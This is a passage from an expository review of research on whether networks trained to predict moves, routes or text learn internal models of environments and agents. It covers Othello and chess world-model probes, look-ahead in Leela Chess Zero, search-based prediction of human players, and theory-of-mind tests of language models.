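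Even with labels, the networks were poor at identifying false beliefs. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of the pedestrian's false beliefs that the network finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect network would score 1, and one that always assumed the pedestrian thinks every place is open would score 0. The network with the bottleneck scored about 0.39. Its score rose to 0.52 when the researchers made false beliefs much more common, so the low score was partly due to the small number of examples in the original data.

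Doering and colleagues also edited the estimates inside the network with the bottleneck. Changing the preference profile to one for a different category raised the probability of places in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Changing the belief estimate to indicate that the pedestrian thought the true destination was closed lowered that destination's probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for pedestrians not used in training. A network that fully applied the simulation's rule would have ruled the destination out.

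The bottleneck network's higher accuracy is also uncertain. In a later comparison with five training runs per network, the network without the bottleneck averaged 25 percent accuracy and the network with it averaged 20 percent.

The network without labels therefore gives evidence only of the second level, inferring lasting habits and preferences. The labelled networks represent beliefs explicitly, but they don't have to track changes in belief either, because the beliefs stay the same throughout a walk. A stronger test of whether a network learns to represent beliefs without labels would train it only on the routes of pedestrians whose false beliefs change during a walk and often affect where they go, then probe it for those beliefs.

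## Experiments with models trained on game records

A game record is a list of moves. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can check exactly what a network has learned about the board. The record doesn't include the players' thoughts, although ratings give a rough measure of their skill. A model of the board (the player's environment) and a model of the player could each help a network predict the next move. The best-known experiment of this kind could only have found a model of the board.

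### A board without a player

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same player, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on millions of games written as lists of the squares played. They didn't give it the rules, but its top prediction was a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

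Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. Probes with two layers misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26.2 percent for an untrained network. Linear probes did much worse than two-layer ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. With those labels, linear probes were over 99 percent accurate from about the middle of the network onwards, as Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Both teams also edited the activations to change the board that the probes read, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

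These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn to encode and use a model of an environment just by predicting moves. But the players in the training games chose at random from the legal moves. If a position has ten legal moves, each has a probability of 1/10, and knowing more about the player cannot bring the average penalty below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Training on these games therefore does not reward a network for representing a player.

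### Estimating a player's skill

Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a network trained on about 130,000 human games of Othello. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this dataset was too small, and trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. It scored 64 percent against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just replaying memorized games.

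Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy in the larger network and 74.7 percent in an untrained one. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the residual stream. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent.

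Modelling the player also helps a predictor of human games. Suppose strong players find a certain move 80 percent of the time, weak players find it 40 percent of the time, and half of all players are strong. A predictor that can't tell them apart gives the move a probability of 60 percent, and its average penalty is 0.97 bits. If it knows the player's strength, the average penalty falls to 0.85 bits. It can reduce its penalty in a similar way wherever strong and weak players tend to choose differently, and the earlier moves of a game are evidence of the player's strength.

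Karvonen trained another probe to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5 percent on the larger network and 69.3 percent on an untrained one, so some of the information could easily be recovered from the text without training the network. When the probe estimated the rating itself, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and this narrow range keeps the average error fairly low even for the untrained network.

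To test whether the network used its estimate of skill, Karvonen took the difference between its average activations in games by strong players and in games by weak ones. In normal games, adding this difference to the larger network's activations raised its score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9 percent. The benefit was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the difference raised the score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent.

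Karvonen's explanation is that a random opening looks like the work of bad players, so the network predicts more bad moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 scrambled games as low skill. The added direction recovered about half of the performance lost through scrambling, so the network could play considerably better than it did when predicting the moves of apparently weak players.

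The network therefore encodes the player's skill and uses it. But skill is a lasting trait, so it belongs to the second of the four levels of modelling. Karvonen did not test whether the network represents a player's plans or possible replies to a move. Other researchers have run such tests on the chess network Leela Chess Zero.

### A board built from small rules

A person could work out the board by replaying the game move by move. A game can last sixty moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay them all in sequence before making a prediction.

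A 2024 analysis that Singh and colleagues build on found that many of the Othello network's neurons follow local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's estimate towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4. This rule is only a good guess because it doesn't check that the line ends in one of the player's own discs, so the network needs other rules to outweigh it when it is wrong.

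Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and recent play, such as whether E2 is empty. In one later layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7.

The researchers then removed the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one particular pattern that makes a square legal, such as a certain diagonal. They measured how often the network's probability for the square fell below a tenth of its original value. For squares outside the middle of the board, it fell that far in 34 percent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8 percent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the output, but other parts of the network usually kept the probability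 from falling that far. The method also misses mechanisms that don't follow short rules, including one that passes changes of ownership from move to move.

A model that uses local rules can still have an internal board, since some of the rules work out the state of the board and others use it to find legal moves. But rules that are usually right may fail in unusual positions.

### Steering a network into illegal moves

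Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in 24 chess networks by playing against them. Their opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. All 24 networks made illegal moves. Against a network trained on ten million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67 percent. A network trained on Karvonen's 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11 percent of games against the random opponent.

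Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in the predictions. One of their opponents chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. Against the networks trained on random games, it forced illegal moves less often than random play did.

This seems to contradict Karvonen's edits, probably because Balogh and Jelasity probed a different part of the network, the last layer. When Karvonen erased a piece from the smaller network's representation of the board at the fifth of its eight layers, 85.5 percent of its moves were legal on the changed board. When the edit was made at the last layer, only 42.5 percent were legal, barely more than the 41 percent without any edit. By the last layer, the network has probably finished using the board to choose a move, though a probe can still find the information there.

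Tests on human games can also make a network's knowledge of the rules look better than it is, because positions in human games resemble one another. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several types of network to output the exact board at every point in ten million human games. Accuracy on new human games had largely levelled off by about 18 million parameters, but clear differences between the types remained on random games of the same length even at about 43 million.

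### Learning a new task from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict moves relies on the board when it learns a new task. Their method, the inductive bias probe, uses invented tasks. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences of moves leading to the same board had the same label. They trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They did this with 100 sets of labels. The test measures which sequences the network treats alike, because random labels leave no correct answer for a board that the network hasn't seen labelled.

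It produces two scores. If m(x) is the network's prediction for a sequence x after the extra training, then before rescaling they are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to different boards).

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same prediction for the same board. It is low if the prediction changes with the order of the moves that led to that board. D-IB measures whether the network distinguishes between different boards, and is low if it treats them as the same. A network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so a good result requires both scores to be high. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect.

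A transformer trained to predict Othello moves gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.70 for R-IB, which measures how similarly a model treats games that reach the same board, and 0.62 for D-IB, which measures how well it distinguishes games that reach different boards. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks. Learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to generalise by board, and it made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

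The network confused different boards more when they had the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.46) than when their legal moves differed (0.63). It thus tended to group boards by their legal next moves. In random games, a predictor needs only the legal moves to predict the next move, although boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones a few moves later.

Other results in the same paper support the idea that the network has an internal board. The transformer trained on Othello correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training. It also did better on two other questions about the board. The test with random labels is harder, because the network has to treat a board as a single unit and ignore everything else in its activations, including the order of the moves. A network could encode every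 square correctly and still fail. The test also used only ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another. It shows that the network doesn't readily rely on an internal board, but not that it lacks one.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defended the claim that models form an internal board against a different objection, that probes may pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all of the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. They then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They took this as evidence that the models had all learnt the board.

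The comparison is weaker than the legal-move scores suggest, because it used models trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, they still made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time on random games. Models that read the same moves can evidently have similar activations without tracking the board accurately. The comparison also doesn't address Vafa and colleagues' argument, because it doesn't test how the models learn new tasks.

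### Kepler and Newton

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with planets, which have no beliefs or goals but follow a known law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to the outputs of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

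*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for nearby places, and it learnt this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. What the network learnt then depended on how many past positions it received. When it received only the last two, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999. When it received 100, they recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit equally well, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

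A short calculation helps to explain the difference. If positions are a short time Δt apart, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that sees only two of a planet's positions needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict the next one. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions because noise affected them less, even though the simulation that produced the data worked out each orbit step by step from the force. However, the evidence that the networks used these methods comes only from probes, not interventions.

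### Outplaying every player in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks that played better than anyone in their training data, whereas a faithful simulation of a weak player would play weakly. Each network had 50 million parameters and learnt from games between human players rated below a set maximum. The networks with maximums of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they nearly always played their most probable move. When they chose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, they did not surpass the players they had learnt from.

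Suppose three players face three kinds of position equally often. Each player always finds the best move in a different kind, and picks at random from four moves in the other two. Each player therefore finds the best move (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2 of the time. A predictor that doesn't know who is playing should give the best move a probability of 1/2 in every position, and each of the other three moves 1/6. Drawing from these probabilities finds the best move half the time, as often as each player does, while always choosing the most probable move finds it every time.

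Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to face each position, drawing moves from the average of the players can't beat the best of them. Always choosing the most probable move can beat the best player, because it works like a majority vote in which the players' independent mistakes cancel out. In the experiments, the improvement came mainly from large gains in a few positions, as expected if the vote removes occasional blunders. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The moves in its training games varied less in common positions, which may have left fewer independent mistakes to cancel.

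A network trained on game records can't just count how many players chose each move in a position, since nearly every position is new after about fifteen moves. It has to generalise from other positions to predict what players like those in its data would tend to do. But it doesn't need to follow any one player's reasoning, and a faithful copy of one player would also make that player's blunders. So playing better than the people in its data is not evidence that a network simulates them.

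Voting doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of averaging from two other ways a model can outperform its sources, using simulated experts who write about invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, averaging let a model answer more than 80 percent of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, a model can still do well if the experts write more often about the subjects they know. A model may also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could, and then it can't be reproducing any single expert's reasoning.

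## Look-ahead in networks trained to predict a searching player

Records of human games leave out the players' thinking. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero avoids this problem because its neural network learns to predict the result of a tree search, a procedure that chooses a move by trying out moves and replies, and researchers know every step of that search. They can then look inside the network for signs that it also looks ahead.

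### What Leela's network predicts

Leela's network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability to each legal move, and the value estimates who will win. The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a path of moves until it reaches a new position, gets the network's value for that position, and updates the average value of every move on the path. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest total of

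Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy rates highly, and shrinks as the search visits them.

Suppose c is 2, values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.65. Move B has a policy probability of only 0.05, but its 4 visits have an average value of 0.7, so its total is 0.9 and the search visits B next.

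After searching, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The policy is trained to predict each move's share of the visits, using cross-entropy loss, or log loss averaged over those shares (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). If B ends up with 480 of 600 visits, training moves the policy's probability for B from 0.05 towards 0.8. The policy therefore predicts a deliberating process. It can't repeat that process step by step, because the search needs a full pass through a network for each of hundreds of positions, and the policy has to make its prediction in a single pass.

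A Leela network guides this search, so predicting it differs from predicting a separate agent. The most studied version learnt from searches guided by an earlier version, so it probably shares many judgments with the search it predicts. This shared origin may matter little for how well a network learns, though. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its networks became equally strong whether they learnt from searches guided by the same type of network or by a quite different one.

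The search also looks for winning moves, so a network can predict its choices by looking ahead for good moves in some other way. The value output, which shares nearly all its layers with the policy, learns from game results. Training to predict the search may therefore not be the only source of any look-ahead in the network.

### Signs of a move two turns ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

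They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, to find positions where rules of thumb probably weren't enough, and puzzles that the main network failed to solve. About 22,500 were left. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the starting position, but if it looks ahead, it should contain some information about the rook's later move.

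The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran the main network on the original board, replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

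In later layers, the third move's square lost its importance and the first move's square became crucial. This is partly because an attention head (one of several parallel units that carry out an attention step) in the twelfth layer copies information from the third move's square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only this pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

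Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as those a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after it arrived.

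Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move from the network's activations. Given the first move's square t, the probe gives each square y the score

(U · h_y) · (V · h_t),

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. A similar formula then finds the square that the piece comes from. The probe reached 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

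The probe shows that the network encodes a future move, and the interventions show that it uses information stored at that move's square. But all this evidence comes from unusually tactical puzzles. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a tree search does.

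### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The network still encoded information about these moves, but probes were less accurate for later ones. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though higher than on an untrained network.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the activations at the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as expected if it weighs the consequences of both. Evidence that the network represents a move the search considers and rejects would more strongly suggest simulation, but neither option was clearly worse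 in these puzzles.

The head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed, and much less in other types of puzzle. The same head responded to similar patterns later in a line, which suggests that the network uses a general method rather than a separate rule for each move. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

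These experiments are good evidence that a network trained to predict a searching player can learn to look ahead, but not that it simulates the search in the strict sense. A network that represents a few moves along one or two lines does much less than a search that visits hundreds of positions, and none of the experiments shows that the network builds a tree or averages the values of the positions it reaches.

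### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues examined the same network's predictions layer by layer. They used a method called the logit lens, which removes the contribution of every layer after a chosen one and turns the result into move probabilities. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct moves first but the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network also gave the winning side's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played.

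The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead had not failed there. The third move's square was still unusually important, and probes found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Cutting the single attention weight between the third and first moves' squares still reduced the probability of the correct move.

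The forgotten solutions tended to be risky. About 87 percent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. To measure this caution, the researchers calculated how each legal move would change factors such as king safety and the opponent's threats, then averaged the changes, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. The early and middle layers favoured attack, while the late layers gave more weight to safety.

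They then changed the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7 percent. Random changes helped much less. But the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so the change should help even where the network has no solution to recover. With the change, the network also solved 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The experiment shows that the weight on reducing threats causes many of the errors, but it is weaker evidence that the change restores particular solutions the network had computed and discarded.

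The network also mispredicts the search in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average. In 77.5 percent of the puzzles, the second-last layer predicted those visits better than the final layer. The researchers think such positions probably never occurred in training, so a preference for safe moves could lower the average loss on ordinary positions while making predictions worse on these puzzles.

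A network's internal search therefore may not determine its output. Finding such a search is not enough to predict what the network will do, and a network that gives a wrong answer may still have looked ahead.

### Planning learnt from reward

Networks can also learn to plan without being trained to predict a searching player. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025) found representations of plans in recurrent networks that learnt the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its own actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) adds evidence that these representations encode future box movements, affect what the network does, and improve over several steps of computation.

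Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that many of the network's channels directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. They also cite a 2019 finding that showing the network the first position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7 percent. The extra time helps because the network is less likely to make a greedy move before its plan has settled. During ordinary play, the network sometimes paces back and forth to gain this time.

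The Sokoban networks choose actions, so planning directly improves their reward. If Leela's policy learns to plan, it does so because planning improves its predictions. The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan without being taught by another planner, but they are not evidence that training on prediction would have the same result.

### Predicting human players with and without search

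If strong players choose moves by calculating ahead, a predictor of their moves should benefit from search. The Maia networks (2020) predict the moves of Lichess players in particular rating bands without any search. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a 50-step tree search like Leela's, using Maia's policy and values. They did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games.

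An unrestricted search would find strong moves that people rarely play. This one approximately chooses the move probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(τ, π),

where τ(a) is the human-trained network's probability for move a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ. A larger λ keeps the search closer to human habits. The table shows how often the top prediction matched the player's move, using the best setting tested for each group.

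| Players | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gain in chess grew with the players' strength and tended to grow with their thinking time. For players rated about 1900, it was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games that gave each player 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Jacob and colleagues suggest that people plan more when they have more time, so modelling their planning helps more.

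*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a system that also predicts how long a person would think about each move and searches longer when the predicted time is longer. Across all ratings, search raised Allie's accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and it improved predictions only for players rated 2300 or above.

Search made a much larger difference to Allie's playing strength. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 when it sampled moves from its predicted probabilities, 2260 when it always played its most probable move, and 2528 with the adaptive search. A single blunder can lose a game while barely lowering average accuracy, so a predictor can score well on expert games without being able to play like an expert.

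A better network can also improve accuracy more than search does. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained in 2026, reached 57.1 percent on Allie's test positions without any search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Some of the earlier gains from search may therefore have come from compensating for weaknesses in the networks.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested whether search improves Maia-3's predictions. The system takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. The fully trained system had 21.9 percent lower log loss than Maia-3 for players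 above 3000.

Stockfish's evaluations improved predictions most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided, and made predictions worse when the player made the mistake. The fully trained system improved on Maia-3 by less than 1 percent for players rated 2500 to 2800, but most of those positions had no Stockfish evaluations, so this doesn't show that search is useless for predicting players below 2800.

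Some of the top players may have used engines, which would make an engine's evaluations unusually good at predicting their moves. Between 76 and 98 percent of the original data above a rating of 3000 came from openly labelled bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but some cheats may have escaped detection. Results from Go make it less likely that cheating explains the whole effect. In Go, search reduced log loss by 1.8 percent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman engines, and by 2.2 percent for games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

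Even for experts, the gain from search doesn't show that a predictor has to simulate the player. When Carlson replaced Stockfish with the full Leela engine, which searches differently, the gains were nearly the same up to a rating of 3000. An engine's evaluations identify moves that fail, and strong players tend to avoid those moves, no matter how they recognise the danger. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Search may therefore improve predictions mainly by finding the same moves as experts, even if it finds them differently.

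## Belief tracking in language models: tests and internal mechanisms

Predicting what characters in a story will do often requires separating what they believe from what is true, because characters miss events and go on acting on outdated beliefs. Predicting chess moves doesn't require separating a player's beliefs about the position from the position itself, since both players see the whole board. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs to others theory of mind. Researchers first tested language models for this ability by scoring their answers, and have since begun to trace how the models produce those answers.

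### Tests and altered tests

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave a series of OpenAI models newly written false-belief tasks like the one about Sally's marble. Jones, Trott and Bergen report in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that the original GPT-3 solved 40 percent of the tasks, two later versions solved 70 and 90 percent, and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Seven-year-old children typically solve about 90 percent. Kosinski argued that the ability had emerged from learning to model language.

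Tomer Ullman responded with eight small alterations, including the transparent container, and the version of GPT-3 that had scored 90 percent failed on them. He argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. But he did not test people on the altered stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults also sometimes failed altered versions when Strachan and colleagues compared models with people in 2024. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't clearly distinguish models from people.

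Melanie Sclar and colleagues, in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), used a program to search for hard stories. The program starts from simple events, such as a character leaving, moving an object or telling someone something, and tries them in different orders. On the stories it selected, GPT-4o was right 9 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never. The models' methods therefore failed on some arrangements of ordinary events, but these figures don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary stories, because the search looked for difficult ones.

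Newer models do much better on the standard tests. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what you know affect your estimate of what someone else thinks. GPT-5 gave almost 100 percent probability to the container where the character believed the object was, and almost none to its real location. GPT-4o gave the believed location only 43 percent in one condition and about 77 percent in others. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering handle altered tests better.

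Scores are lower on broader tests of social understanding. In *ZenGen* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72 percent, and no model came close to a perfect score on any part of the test. Questions that required separating a character's belief from the truth were among the harder ones. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher.

### What a model can learn from text

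Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, asked how much of people's performance a system could match by learning from text. They gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which someone moves an object, either in front of the character who first placed it or while that character is away. Each passage stopped just before naming a place, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the old and new places. The passages mentioned both places equally often and varied which came first and last, so a rule that always picked the most recently mentioned place would be right only half the time.

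In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, the average model 56.4 percent, and people 82.7 percent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

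The models matched people in one respect. Both were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This effect was no larger in people than in some of the models, so people could have learned it from patterns in language.

The results don't show that the successful models use only surface statistics, the lowest of the four levels of modelling. A network trained only on text might still learn to track beliefs, because doing so helps it predict stories. The largest models in the main sample had only about 32 billion parameters, so the study probably underestimates what a model can learn from text.

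### Recognising a belief and predicting an action

To predict an agent, a model has to use the agent's beliefs as well as recognise them. Suppose a carton of milk in a shop has gone sour, and a customer picks it up and walks to the till. A model can be asked whether the customer knows the milk is sour, what the customer will do next, and whether that would be reasonable. *SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a set of stories with questions like these, and found that the leading models of the time were much better at the first question than at the other two.

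Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined this gap in three smaller models. In 99.4 percent of cases, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew, but it correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 percent. The model usually predicted that characters would act on facts they didn't know.

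Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 percent. Adding brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7 percent, so the model could evidently predict better than it normally did. The gap may also be partly an artefact of the test. The stories are about things that characters don't know, so a model that tends to answer "unaware" will do well on the first question without following the story closely.

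Giving Llama examples with answers raised its accuracy on questions about behaviour to 66 percent, but lowered its accuracy in judging that behaviour from 26.2 to 14 percent. On two other tests the gap was smaller, and for one model it was reversed. Saxena and colleagues did not test frontier models, so their figures don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

Similar failures occur when models have to act themselves. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, describe a model that correctly infers that its negotiation partner wants firewood, then offers water. It makes a suitable offer when explicitly told to consider what the partner wants. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on a task that required them to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Telling them to reason about one another at a particular depth did not reliably change their behaviour. But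 most models couldn't produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction, so their failure to coordinate may have little to do with beliefs.

### Parsing, tracking and reasoning

A language model that wrongly answers a question about a long story may have misread the story, lost track of events, or reasoned badly about what a character knows. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* by giving some of the work to an ordinary program. The language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as opening a cupboard or telling someone something. The program then carries out each action that is possible and records the result. Finally, the language model uses this record to answer the question.

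This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.4 to 90.9 percent on MMToM-QA, a test about people looking for things at home, and from 40.5 to 79.3 percent on FanToM, a test about conversations that some characters miss. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mainly through unreliable reading and tracking, not poor reasoning about beliefs.

The program's improvement on MMToM-QA came from questions about goals, which complicates this conclusion. With the program, Sonnet's score on those questions rose from 51.5 to 89 percent, while its score on questions about beliefs barely changed, going from 93.3 to 92.7 percent. The program also records which objects each character has seen and which statements each has heard. Keeping track of this is a large part of working out what a character believes, so the experiment can't cleanly separate tracking events from reasoning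 about beliefs.

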